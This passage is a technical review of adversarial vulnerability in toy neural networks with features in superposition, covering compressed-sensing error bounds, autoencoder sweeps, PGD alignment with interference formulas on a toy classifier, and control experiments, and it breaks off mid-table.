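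*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) proves a bound on the reconstruction error that has no probability of failure, given a suitable W and decoder. Every small set of columns of W must behave almost like a set of orthogonal directions, a condition called restricted isometry. Among all inputs that would explain the hidden layer to within an error of η, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If W satisfies the condition for inputs with up to S active features, then for every such input and every hidden-layer error e of length at most η, the reconstruction is off by at most Cη, where C is about 8.8 for a reasonably good W. Randomness matters only for finding such a W. A random Gaussian matrix almost always qualifies if S is at most some constant times m/log(n/m).

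This theorem also applies to attacks on the input. Because W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, the decoder receives the original hidden layer plus an error Wδ. In a tight frame, this error has length at most ε√(n/m). If W also meets the isometry condition, the error in recovering the original x is at most 8.8ε√(n/m), even if an attacker chooses δ and no matter how many inputs it changes.

The limit gives little reassurance for small networks. With five features per dimension, it allows an error of about 20ε, while the best attack on the linear network changes the output by only 5ε. A better decoder could improve the constant but not remove the factor √(n/m), because, as the linear calculation showed, the best attack on feature i has the same effect on the hidden layer as raising feature i alone by ε√(n/m). Any decoder that correctly recovers sparse inputs must include this increase in its output, so its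 error under attack is at least ε√(n/m).

Compression amplifies random noise by the same factor because it mixes the noise from all n inputs, including noise on absent features, into m numbers. *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (Arias-Castro and Eldar, 2011) shows that this holds approximately for most standard matrices, not only for tight frames.

The toy autoencoder meets neither requirement of the theorem by Candes and colleagues. Its decoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, and Elhage and colleagues say compressed-sensing algorithms are much more powerful in principle. Its feature directions also violate the isometry condition, which requires every set of up to four directions to be linearly independent, even for inputs with one active feature. The two directions in an antipodal pair are linearly dependent, as are the three in a triangle and any three in a pentagon. The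 model can still recover single features from these arrangements because the features are never negative, which the theorem does not assume.

Simple decoders can also have worst-case guarantees, but they need much wider layers. Shi and colleagues review a result for a single linear readout that must recover every input with at most k active features to within a fixed error. The required width grows almost in proportion to k², compared with k for the decoder of Candes and colleagues. A simpler bound limits the interference at any readout to k times the largest overlap, if the directions have unit length and no feature exceeds 1 in size. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.2, so the bound for ten active features is at least 2, which is too loose to be useful when features lie between 0 and 1.

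Gorton and Lewis's remark is more accurate if the network has to reconstruct the perturbed input x + δ instead of the original x. The perturbed input is not sparse, because δ slightly changes every entry. For such an input, the error allowed by Candes and colleagues' guarantee depends on the sum of the absolute values of all entries except the S largest, divided by √S. A dense perturbation of L2 length ε can make that sum almost as large as ε√n, and the allowed error then grows to a multiple of ε√(n/S).

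A bound proportional to the L2 length of the dense part would be more useful, but it is hard to guarantee for every input. *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2013) cites an earlier result that the best possible constant under strong compression is √(n/m). *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) says that such a guarantee requires many more measurements.

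*Sparse Recovery by Non-convex Optimization* (2008) reports a result by Wojtaszczyk for matrices drawn at random, with enough measurements for the number of active features. For any input fixed before the matrix is drawn, the L2 bound holds with high probability, and its constant does not depend on the input. But an attacker on a trained network chooses δ after W is fixed and, in these experiments, with full knowledge of W.

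## Measured vulnerability as features per dimension rise

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on data of varying sparsity, attacked each network, and compared the damage with the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in 2025. Both groups found that vulnerability rises with superposition. However, they varied superposition indirectly, by changing the sparsity of the data, which also affects attacks in other ways.

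### The first measurement

Elhage and colleagues used the calculated attacks described earlier, with an L2 budget of 0.1 of the average input length, and measured vulnerability relative to a network without superposition. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension, ‖W‖²_F / m.

The linear model predicted that vulnerability would grow as √F, F or F², depending on the measure of harm, where F is the number of features per dimension. A threefold rise would therefore take nine, three or 1.7 features per dimension, respectively. The measured curve runs parallel to F, so the most natural interpretation is that vulnerability grows in proportion to F.

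The ReLU may explain why vulnerability grows as F and not as F², which the linear model predicts if the harm is a squared error. The attack changes the target's readout by ε√F, which adds ε²F to the squared error if the network was reconstructing that feature well. On sparse inputs, the ReLU sets most of the other readouts to zero, so they add little. The same attack adds ε² in a network without superposition, which is smaller by a factor of F. This argument assumes evenly spread directions of unit length and the same ε for both networks. Like the other calculations below, it is elementary arithmetic and not a published finding.

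### Thirty networks from dense to sparse

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 autoencoders with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied the feature density, 1 − S, exponentially from 1.0 to 0.1. The network trained at density 1.0, where every feature is present in every input, is their baseline without superposition. They report the vulnerability of each other network as a multiple of the baseline's.

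The earlier, calculated attack does the most damage to a single readout, but Gorton and Lewis point out that it could be far from the worst attack on the squared error of the whole output, so they rely mainly on the single noisy gradient step described earlier, with the same budget. In a linear tight frame, one step is enough to cause the largest possible output change, because the gradient always lies in the space of directions that the network stretches by n/m. With a ReLU there is no such guarantee, and further steps might do more damage, so the measured vulnerabilities are lower bounds.

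As the data become sparser, features per dimension rise, with a temporary plateau where antipodal pairs dominate. Vulnerability rises too, except for a drop when the features settle into antipodal pairs, which Gorton and Lewis call striking. It rises again as the network packs features more tightly.

In an appendix, Gorton and Lewis repeat the experiment with the calculated attack of Elhage and colleagues. Superposition begins when 1/(1 − S) is about 1.7, and the network moves beyond antipodal pairs at about 4. With this attack, features per dimension and vulnerability have a correlation of about 0.99. Gorton and Lewis give no correlation for their main attack. Shi and colleagues repeat the 0.99 figure in their survey without saying which attack it belongs to, which makes the relationship look tidier than it does in the main results.

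The formula Gorton and Lewis give for features per dimension appears to contain an error. It divides ‖W‖²_F by n, which their setup defines as the number of features, 100. With that divisor, a network that stored all 100 features at unit length would score only 1. Yet they say that a value above 1 means the network must be using superposition, which makes sense only if the divisor is the number of hidden dimensions, 20. Their background discussion uses n for the number of dimensions, so the letter probably changed meaning between the two passages. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, uses the same kind of network and the same formula, but sets n to 20. The error does not affect the correlation, because dividing every value by the same constant leaves it unchanged.

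### What a correlation of 0.99 can show

The correlation would be almost as high if vulnerability grew with the square root or the square of features per dimension (F), rather than in proportion to F. If 30 networks had values of F spread evenly between 1 and 3, F would have a correlation of 0.998 with √F and 0.992 with F². To tell which growth rate fits best, one would need to fit all three curves and compare their errors.

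The correlation is also weak evidence of causation. Both quantities rise as the data become sparser, and any two quantities that rise steadily along the same sweep will be highly correlated. If the densities are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, about seven of the 30 networks lie before the point where superposition begins, 11 lie between there and the end of the antipodal range, and 12 lie beyond it. The first seven should all have about one feature per dimension, so they can be used to locate the start of the curve but not to estimate its slope.

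The antipodal drop is more informative because the networks become less vulnerable to the gradient attack even though sparsity keeps increasing and features per dimension don't fall. Neither sparsity nor features per dimension can therefore fully explain vulnerability. The drop also seems to depend on the attack, since a correlation of 0.99 makes a comparable drop under the calculated attack unlikely. This agrees with the linear gain at a single readout, which rises from the triangle to the antipodal pair, although the ReLU might produce a drop when the error is summed over all readouts. An attack with many steps and several random starting points would help show whether antipodal networks are more robust or a single gradient step just works badly on them.

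### What else changes with sparsity

Gorton and Lewis describe sparsity as an instrumental variable, meaning one that they vary in order to change superposition, the quantity of interest. The method supports a causal conclusion only if sparsity affects vulnerability through superposition alone. But in this experiment sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, the size of the budget and the number of active ReLUs.

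The budget is a fixed fraction of the input's length, so it is smaller for sparse inputs, which are shorter. The table below gives approximate values for 100 features, assuming the budget is set separately for each network's data.

| Density | Active features | Stage in the sweep | Input length | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | Baseline | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.59 | 59 | Superposition begins | 4.4 | 0.44 |
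| 0.25 | 25 | Packing goes beyond antipodal pairs | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 10 | Sparsest network | 1.8 | 0.18 |

In the densest network, the attacker's budget is larger than the average feature value of 0.5. In the sparsest network, it is about a third of an active feature's average value. If the two networks responded to perturbations in the same way, the smaller budget alone would make the added squared error ten times smaller in the last row than in the first. This reduction works against the reported trend, so the trend may well be stronger than the experiments show.

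Measured vulnerability depends on how the researchers turned errors into a score, and neither paper gives a formula. Suppose the score divides the error caused by the attack by the error on clean inputs. A network that stores 20 features perfectly and outputs the average value for the other 80 has a clean squared error of 6.7 at a density of 1.0, but only 2.5 at 0.1, because features that are usually zero are easier to guess. Dividing by the clean error would therefore offset part of the effect of the smaller attack budget. It would also make superposition look harmful even when the attack does no additional damage, because networks use superposition to lower the clean error, and a lower clean error raises the score.

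Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that comparing networks across densities is delicate because the evaluation data change. They argue that this should bias the comparison against their result, because sparse inputs close more ReLUs and so make the networks look more robust. Their argument about the ReLUs is good, and the shrinking budget supports it, but they do not address how the score is normalized. The rise in vulnerability is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret without knowing what the score measures.

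Networks trained on sparse data store more features, but under an L2 budget, having more targets helps an attacker only if the features overlap. If every stored feature has its own dimension, the attacker can change the output by at most ε, whether the network stores one feature or 20, because spreading the budget over more features leaves less for each. Overlapping directions let the contributions add up at the same readout. The number of features alone would matter more under an L∞ budget, where the attacker can change each additional feature by up to ε, but neither group used such a budget in these experiments.

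Arbitrary scaling of the weights doesn't explain the ratio, because the toy autoencoder uses W both to compress the input and to read it out. Doubling the length of every direction would multiply the readouts by four before the bias and ruin the reconstruction. In many other networks, a layer can multiply its weights by a constant and the next layer can undo the change, so ‖W‖²_F could take almost any value regardless of the number of features.

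The researchers could easily test how much the changing data matter by attacking all 30 networks on the same inputs with the same ε, and repeating this at several densities. They would need to report clean and attacked errors separately, because a network trained on sparse data would reconstruct dense inputs poorly even without an attack. If vulnerability still rose with features per dimension at each density, differences in the attacked inputs could not be the cause.

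### Adversarially trained autoencoders

A second set of networks provides a partial check on the link between features per dimension and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis trained these autoencoders over the same range of densities, but on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with perturbations limited to 10% of each input's length. At a given density, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than the networks with standard training.

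Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar. To save computation, they trained against the best attack on one randomly chosen feature. This reduced superposition, but they had to raise the attack to 80% of the input's length to eliminate it. On the sparsest data in the table above, that would be a perturbation of length 1.5, even though no feature exceeds 1. When data is sparse, the benefits of superposition to the network evidently outweigh the harm from attacks much stronger than the usual 10%.

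Gorton and Lewis use the adversarially trained networks to help address the worry about changing data. Two networks trained at the same density can face the same kind of inputs and the same perturbation budget, so differences in inputs or budget can't explain why one is more robust. Vulnerability also rises with superposition across these networks.

This comparison removes the main confounds of the sweep but introduces another. Adversarial training rewards robustness directly, however the network achieves it, so less superposition might be the cause of the robustness or a side effect of other changes. Training time may also differ, since Gorton and Lewis trained the robust networks for 150,000 steps and cite the common practice of training for longer when the data include attacks.

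Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks are often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so something besides this ratio also affects vulnerability. They conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others. However, when they drew each network as a graph with features as nodes and squared overlaps as edges, the robust networks had very similar structures to the standard ones trained at the same sparsity.

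Shorter feature directions are another possible reason. Suppose a tight frame has 100 unit directions in 20 dimensions, and all of them are shortened until the measured number of features per dimension falls from 5 to 2.5. Ignoring the ReLU, the best L2 attack on one readout then has a gain of 1.12. A tight frame of 50 unit directions also measures 2.5, but the gain is 1.58. The network with shortened directions would be more robust at the same measured level of superposition, but it would return only half of each feature's value. Adversarial training might make this tradeoff worthwhile. The lengths of the individual directions would show whether this happened.

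Evidence suggests that adversarially trained networks discard some features altogether. Elimadi found that adversarially trained autoencoders dropped more features than standard ones at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. When 70 of the 100 features were much weaker than the rest, the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every level.

Dropped features complicate another comparison that Gorton and Lewis make. They compared the overlap matrices of a standard and a robust network and found about twice as much interference on average in the standard one. A dropped feature fills a row and a column of the matrix with zeros, which lowers the average even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis also show that attacked inputs activate many interfering features in the standard network but few in the robust one. This would be expected if superposition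 makes the attack work, but a network that stores fewer features would show some of this pattern anyway, because changing a dropped feature has no effect on the output and a gradient attack therefore mostly leaves it alone.

Adversarial training does not seem to reduce superposition in every network. Shi and colleagues contrast the toy result with that of Bereska and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to estimate an effective number of features in trained networks. That number could increase as the networks became more robust, particularly when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. The estimate depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

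### Which error counts as harm

An attack on an image classifier is harmful because the picture still shows the same thing after the change. In the toy autoencoder, the inputs are the features, so changing an input also changes what it represents. If an attacker raises input 7 from 0 to 0.05, feature 7 is present at 0.05, and a perfect network should output 0.05. That output is an error when compared with the original input x, but not when compared with the perturbed input x + δ.

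A network with as many dimensions as features can copy its input exactly. If its error is the distance between its output and the original input, every perturbation of length ε causes an error of length ε, even though the network is working correctly. Comparing the output with the perturbed input instead always gives an error of zero. The network then counts as perfectly robust, and we cannot say how many times more vulnerable another network is, because that would mean dividing by zero.

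Gorton and Lewis's baseline is different because it has only 20 dimensions for 100 features. Suppose it copies 20 features and outputs the average, 0.5, for the other 80. On fully dense data, its clean squared error is 80/12, or about 6.7, and the perturbation budget is 0.58. The worst perturbation adds 0.33 to the error if the target is the original input, but 3.3 if the target is the perturbed input. In the second case, the attacker moves only the 80 features the network doesn't copy, pushing each further from 0.5, which raises the reconstruction error by half without changing the output.

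The baseline is what every other network is compared with, so a tenfold difference in its added error could change the whole vulnerability curve. The choice matters less for the largest change in the error vector itself, before squaring and without counting the error that was already there:

| Network | Measured against the original input | Measured against the perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has its own dimension | ε | 0 |
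| 20 features copied, 80 ignored | ε | ε |
| All features in antipodal pairs, with ReLU | 1.41ε | 1.41ε |
| Tight frame with five features per dimension, no ReLU | 5ε | 4ε |

The antipodal pair has the same worst case under both definitions, but different attacks produce it. When feature 1 is active, the attacker moves the output farthest from the original input by raising one feature of the pair and lowering the other equally. The attacker creates the largest discrepancy between the output and the perturbed input by changing only feature 2. The output for feature 1 then changes by the opposite amount, while the output for feature 2 does not change, which gives two errors of equal size. An attack that is optimal under one definition may therefore be a poor test under the other.

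The published descriptions don't all specify whether the error under attack is measured against the original input or the perturbed one. Gorton and Lewis write the loss as a function of the perturbed input alone. Read literally, this means the error in reconstructing the perturbed input, but the target could also be fixed without appearing in the notation. Elhage and colleagues say only that they chose the attack that most harmed performance. Elimadi explicitly keeps the target at the original input, and uses this to explain why adversarial training drops features. Ignoring a feature protects the network from changes to it, as long as the network's output doesn't have to match those changes. If the target were the perturbed input, the attacker could still raise the error by changing a dropped feature.

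Neither definition isolates interference. Comparing the output with the original input penalizes a network for responding correctly to a changed feature, and comparing it with the perturbed input penalizes a network for features it never stored. A better measure would be the change in one feature's readout when the attacker can change every feature except that one. The correct value is then the same before and after the attack, so the two definitions agree. A network without overlapping features would score zero. In a linear tight frame the score would be ε√(F − 1), which rises most steeply just as superposition begins. Neither group reports this measurement, although they could have made it with the networks they trained.

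The problem is easier with a classifier, because small changes in the evidence for each class usually leave the correct class unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct class after every perturbation of their toy classifier's input, and count an attack as successful only if the network's prediction changes while the correct class stays the same.

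## Whether attacks found by search follow the interference directions

The attacks calculated for the autoencoder use the overlaps by construction, so they cannot show whether an attacker who only follows the gradient of the loss would exploit the same overlaps. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* by running PGD on a toy classifier and comparing the perturbations it found with a formula. They later revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*.

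### The toy classifier

The classifier's input is a list of numbers divided into n equal-sized groups, one for each class. Each number is evidence for its class, and the true class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The numbers follow the same sparse distribution as the autoencoder's inputs.

The network compresses all this evidence into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and computes one readout per class:

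h = Ex

z_c = w_c·h

The encoder E has one column for each input number, and w_c is the readout direction of class c. The network predicts the class with the largest readout. The main version has no ReLU or bias. Stevinson and colleagues trained it with the cross-entropy loss, which turns the readouts into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the true class. The classifier only has to rank the true class first, so interference causes an error only when it moves another class above the true one.

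Such a network works well only on sparse inputs. With seven classes, three inputs per class and two hidden dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues measured an accuracy of 34% when every input was nonzero, and 98% when each input was nonzero with probability 0.02. The sparse task is much easier because about four in five of the examples with any nonzero inputs have exactly one, and the network only has to name the class that input belongs to.

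After training, inputs of the same class have aligned directions, and the readout matrix is close to the transpose of the encoder. Each class therefore has a single direction w_c, which the network uses both to encode the evidence and to read it out. The classes correspond to the individual inputs in the autoencoder, and the overlaps are the inner products between class directions.

An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction without changing the true class, which is recomputed from the perturbed group sums. Raising the evidence for class b above that for class a therefore doesn't count, because the new prediction is correct.

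### The best perturbation between two classes

Suppose the true class is a and the attacker wants the network to predict b. The attacker has to raise the margin z_b − z_a above zero. A perturbation δ changes the hidden layer by Eδ, so it changes the margin by

(w_b − w_a)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

As with a single readout, the best perturbation under an L2 budget points along the vector on the right:

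δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Under an L∞ budget, only the signs of this vector's entries matter. The formula also holds when the readout matrix is not the transpose of the encoder, because the derivation does not require it to be.

If the encoder does share its directions with the readout, the attacker changes each input of class c in proportion to

w_c·w_b − w_c·w_a

How much an attacker gains by changing the evidence for class c depends on c's overlap with the target class b minus its overlap with the true class a. Without superposition, this difference is zero for every class except a and b, so the best attack raises the evidence for b, lowers the evidence for a and changes nothing else. In superposition, almost every class overlaps more with one of the two than with the other, so the attacker also gains by changing the inputs for other classes, even those unrelated to a or b.

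In an idealized network, the success rule makes the other classes indispensable. Let every class direction have length 1 and let x_c stand for the total evidence for class c after the attack. The margin is then

z_b − z_a = (1 − w_a·w_b)(x_b − x_a) + Σ (w_c·w_b − w_c·w_a) x_c

where the sum runs over all classes except a and b. The attack succeeds only if x_a is still larger than x_b, which makes the first term negative. The margin can be positive only if interference from the other classes outweighs it. So in this network every successful attack relies on interference, whatever method the attacker used to find it. Trained networks can depart from this somewhat, because classes with longer directions have an unfair advantage that an attacker could use without any help from other classes. Like the calculations for the autoencoder, this one and those below are elementary and not published findings,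 except where a source is named.

### Seven classes in two dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate the attack with a network that has seven classes and two hidden dimensions. PGD starts from an input of class 2 and changes it so that the network predicts class 6. The size and sign of each change follow from the positions of the class directions in the plane, although the changes look arbitrary at first. They do not consist of raising the evidence for class 6. The researchers contrast this result with two common intuitions about adversarial examples, that attacks add features of the target class and that they are erratic changes which knowing the network's features would not help to predict.

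An idealized version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Place the seven class directions evenly around a circle, numbered in order, with one input per class. Let the input contain evidence of 0.5 for class 1 and nothing else. The readout is 0.5 for class 1 and 0.31 for each of its neighbours, classes 2 and 7. An attacker who wants the network to predict class 2, with an L2 budget of 0.12, should make these changes:

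| Class | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 2 | Change to its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true class) | 1 | 0.62 | −0.028 |
| 2 (target) | 0.62 | 1 | +0.028 |
| 3 | −0.22 | 0.62 | +0.063 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.22 | +0.050 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.050 |
| 7 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.063 |

The readout of class 1 falls to 0.403 and that of class 2 rises to 0.409, so the prediction changes. The true class is still class 1 by a wide margin, with evidence of 0.472 compared with 0.063 for the runner-up, class 3.

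The attacker changes classes 3 and 7 more than twice as much as classes 1 and 2, the two whose ranking it is trying to reverse. Class 3 lies on the far side of the target, class 2, so raising it moves the hidden layer away from class 1 and past class 2. Class 7 lies on the opposite side, and lowering it has the same effect. Class 5 is equally far from classes 1 and 2, so changing it would use up budget without helping the attack. Together, classes 1 and 2 account for only 11% of the squared length of the perturbation.

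The smallest budget that can produce this error is 0.116. If the attacker cannot change classes 1 and 2, the minimum rises only to 0.123. An attacker who can change only classes 1 and 2 cannot succeed with any budget, because on this input the network ranks the two classes correctly as long as the others stay at zero. The perturbation in the table pushes classes 6 and 7 below zero. If the attacker has to keep all inputs at zero or above, the minimum is 0.156.

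### How closely PGD matches the formula

To see whether PGD finds such perturbations in trained networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks at each of three sizes, starting from different random weights, and ran 1,000 attacks on each. The attacks had an L2 budget of 0.2 and were untargeted, meaning that PGD searched only for a higher loss and could end at any wrong class. For each successful attack, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between PGD's perturbation and the best perturbation according to the formula, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

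The average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random perturbations of the same length had an average similarity of about 0.

An independent replication in 2026 used a sparsity of 0.98, 50 PGD steps and five restarts, and found a similarity of 1.00 at all three sizes. As a tougher comparison, the replicators also drew random directions, kept only those that fooled the network, and measured how well these matched the formula.

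| Classes | Dimensions | PGD, Stevinson and colleagues | PGD, replication | Random directions that succeeded, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The replicators attribute their higher figures to when the attacks stopped. Stevinson and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as the prediction changed, whereas the replicators kept running PGD to find the most damaging perturbation. The loss gradient, worked out in the next part, supports this explanation.

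Stevinson and colleagues also tested a version with a bias and a ReLU on each readout. The similarities were 0.96 with 30 classes and 0.92 with 90, the same as without the ReLU. They left out the six-class network because some of its readouts stayed at zero throughout training. Nearly every input to that network had a single nonzero number, so the random starting weights determined whether a class's readout was positive or negative before the ReLU. A negative readout received no gradient, so training couldn't correct it.

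Stevinson and colleagues also tested two attacks that do not compute gradients, using a budget of 0.1. SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby points. Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.86 when there were 30 classes and 0.79 when there were 90. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. With 90 classes, its similarity was 0.55, compared with 0.97 for PGD in the same test. They regard these results as preliminary evidence that the pattern may not be specific to attacks that use gradients. The SPSA result is weak evidence for this, because SPSA also follows the gradient, with some error.

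The researchers also report a strong correlation between the change to each class's inputs and the inner product of that class's direction with Eδ, the overall movement of the hidden layer. This result is harder to interpret because Eδ is itself made up of the changes to the inputs, so any perturbation tends to agree with it. With evenly spread directions, the typical similarity for a random perturbation is √(m/n), or about 0.53 with seven classes in two dimensions. Random directions score about 0 in the comparison with the formula, which confirms that it does not have this problem.

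### Why close alignment is almost guaranteed

Stevinson and colleagues reason that the best attacks exploit interference and that PGD closely matches the best attacks, so PGD exploits interference. The conclusion is sound for these networks, but the close match is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because PGD would match the best attacks in any linear classifier.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows why. Write p_c for the probability that the network gives to class c. For an input of class a, the gradient with respect to the input is

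Σ p_c Eᵀ(w_c − w_a)

with the sum running over all the wrong classes. Each term is the formula's best perturbation toward one wrong class, weighted by how likely the network considers that class. Once a single wrong class b has most of this weight, the gradient points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a), and PGD moves in exactly the predicted direction. Nothing in this calculation requires the class directions to overlap.

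The weights also help explain why the similarity was below 1 in the original experiment. Early in an attack, several wrong classes may have comparable probabilities, and PGD then moves in a mixture of their directions. More classes add more directions to the mixture, which would fit the lower similarity for 90 classes. If PGD continues after the prediction has changed to b, b's probability rises and the mixture narrows to a single direction.

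The replicators confirmed that alignment is not specific to superposition. They ran targeted attacks between every ordered pair of classes and found similarities above 0.96 for both successful and failed attacks. PGD matched the formula even when n equaled m and each class had its own dimension. Those attacks did not succeed, so a high similarity does not mean that a network is vulnerable.

The objection also applies to the version with a ReLU. Its hidden layer is still a linear function of the input, and wherever the readouts of a and b are both positive, the margin between them changes exactly as it does in the linear network. A readout that the ReLU sets to zero would change the gradient, but there is little reason to target a class whose readout is far below zero before the ReLU when others are closer. A network with several nonlinear layers before the readout would be a harder test.

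Counting only successful attacks raises the similarity further. If the margin between a and b is M on the original input, an attack of length ε changes the ranking of the two only if its cosine similarity with the formula is at least

M / (ε ‖Eᵀ(w_b − w_a)‖)

The similarity must be at least the smallest sufficient budget divided by the budget used. In the example with seven classes, the smallest sufficient budget was 0.116. Any perturbation of length 0.12 that makes the network rank class 2 above class 1 therefore has a similarity of at least 0.97, however the attacker found it. With a budget of 0.2, the minimum is 0.58.

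This explains why random directions score so much higher when only the successful ones are counted. They mostly succeed on inputs with a small margin, where a modest similarity is enough, so the last column of the table does not show how much similarity is needed on the inputs that PGD attacked. Harder inputs require more. Stevinson and colleagues also excluded perturbations shorter than ε. This may have tilted their sample towards hard inputs, since an attack that stops at the first changed prediction uses less of its budget on easy ones.

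The statistical test has a similar limitation. With a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for each network size, it rejects the hypothesis that attacks are random with respect to the arrangement of the features, but hardly anyone would expect that of an attack that follows the gradient. Random successful directions are a better comparison, and PGD still scores well above them, most clearly with 90 classes.

### The changes to unrelated classes

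The part of the perturbation that falls on classes other than a and b distinguishes superposition from linearity in general. The formula assigns these classes no change unless there are overlaps, in which case it assigns each of them a particular change, and an attack that left them unchanged would match the formula poorly.

For unit directions spread evenly, classes a and b account for a share of

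(1 − w_a·w_b) m/n

of the best perturbation's squared length. All three network sizes in the experiment have three classes per dimension. If a and b are at right angles, they account for one third of the squared length, and the unrelated classes for the other two thirds. An attack that only raised b and lowered a would have a similarity of √(1/3), or 0.58. The same ceiling applies to an attack whose changes to unrelated classes had no connection with their overlaps.

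That gives a more useful baseline than 0, and the measured values for PGD are far above it. An overall similarity of 0.92 requires a similarity of at least 0.88 over the unrelated classes alone, and 0.96 requires at least 0.94. If the trained directions are spread about as evenly as this calculation assumes, PGD's changes to classes unrelated to the error it causes must therefore follow the overlaps closely. Assuming that a and b are at right angles is reasonable in the larger networks, where most overlaps are small. With six classes in two dimensions, however, the ceiling ranges from 0.41 for neighbouring directions to 0.82 for opposite ones.

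By the same calculation, SPSA's similarity of 0.79 requires a match of at least 0.66 over the unrelated classes. Square Attack's similarity is below the ceiling of 0.58, so an attack could reach its value of 0.55 by changing only the evidence for the true class and the target. This result therefore does not show that an attack without gradients finds the predicted changes to unrelated classes, although the success rule makes it unlikely that Square Attack made none of them.

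Stevinson and colleagues checked the unrelated classes more directly. They trained a network in which they forced the direction of class 1 to stay at right angles to all the others, while the rest remained in superposition. The formula then predicts that an attack between two of the other classes will not change the inputs of class 1. In the attack they show, from class 5 to class 3, PGD changed the inputs of the overlapping classes but not those of class 1.

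The calculation for unit directions suggests an experiment that would provide evidence about the attacks' success as well as their direction. Researchers could freeze the inputs of every class except a and b and run PGD again with the same budget. If the trained networks are close to the idealized one, the attacks should succeed only on inputs where the evidence already present for other classes favours b. If researchers instead froze the inputs of a and b and let PGD change only those of the unrelated classes, the attacks should succeed almost as often as before.

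## Whether superposition or limited capacity causes the vulnerability

PGD matches the formula even in networks whose class directions don't overlap, so the match alone doesn't show that overlap makes a classifier vulnerable. A network with fewer dimensions than classes also has limited capacity, which alone might make it fragile. Stevinson and colleagues ran three control experiments on the toy classifier to separate the two explanations, and the independent replication added a comparison between pairs of classes.

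### As many dimensions as classes

The first control gives the network as many dimensions as classes (n = m). The network learned class directions at right angles to one another, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. The margin formula predicts this, because a successful attack requires interference from other classes.

However, the revised paper also reports robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack. For n = m, this is 98.7% with two dimensions and 92.0% with five. If every failure were a successful attack, 1,000 attempts would produce about 13 successes with two dimensions and 80 with five, so chance cannot explain a count of zero.

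Imperfect training probably explains most of the difference. If the class directions are at right angles but one class's readout is 5% too strong, the network prefers that class even when its evidence is slightly weaker than the true class's. An attacker can exploit this by making the evidence for the two classes nearly equal. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 and measured 100% and 97.3%, although their attack was stronger. Inputs that the network misclassifies without an attack could also lower robust accuracy without adding to the count of successful attacks.

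A looser definition of failure is a less likely explanation. If robust accuracy counted attacks that change the true class, a budget of 0.2 could defeat about 28% of inputs with a single active value between 0 and 1. This calculation and those below are not published findings. The first version of the paper reported 100% robust accuracy for two classes in two dimensions at budgets from 0.05 to 0.5, which agrees with the count of zero. Successful attacks at n = m are therefore absent in an ideal network and rare in a well-trained one.

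This control removes both overlap and limited capacity, so it still doesn't separate their effects. Shi and colleagues point out that it tests the mechanism by changing the width relative to the number of classes, and does not give a narrow layer an orthogonal representation.

### More classes at a fixed width

In the second control, Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and varied the number of classes. In the first version of the paper, which used two dimensions, clean accuracy (measured without an attack) was 100% with two classes and at least 99.5% with eight. Robust accuracy fell much further, so the networks became vulnerable while they still had enough capacity for the ordinary task.

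The fall is close to what we would expect from interference alone. The calculated values below assume that the class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, that each class has one input, and that only one input is active, with a random value between 0 and 1. They also assume an L2 budget and an attacker who cannot push inputs below zero.

| Classes in two dimensions | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.05 | Calculated | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Calculated |
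|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 94.9% | 91% | 88.1% | 83% |
| 6 | 87.0% | 87% | 75.4% | 74% |
| 8 | 77.7% | 81% | 56.3% | 62% |

In this calculation, the attacker succeeds when the evidence for the true class is below a threshold, which rises as more classes share the circle. With a budget of 0.1, the threshold is 0.17 for four classes and 0.38 for eight. The measured values are all within six percentage points of the calculated ones, so little of the vulnerability is left to attribute to a more general kind of fragility.

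The results at the largest budget, 0.5, are less reliable. Robust accuracy for four classes was 99.4%, higher than at either of the smaller budgets. Accuracy under the worst possible attack cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. PGD may have overshot, changing the true class along with the prediction, so that its attacks no longer counted as successes.

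The revised paper compares networks with two and five dimensions. The table gives its figures beside those of the replication.

| n/m | m = 2, reported | m = 2, replication | m = 5, reported | m = 5, replication |
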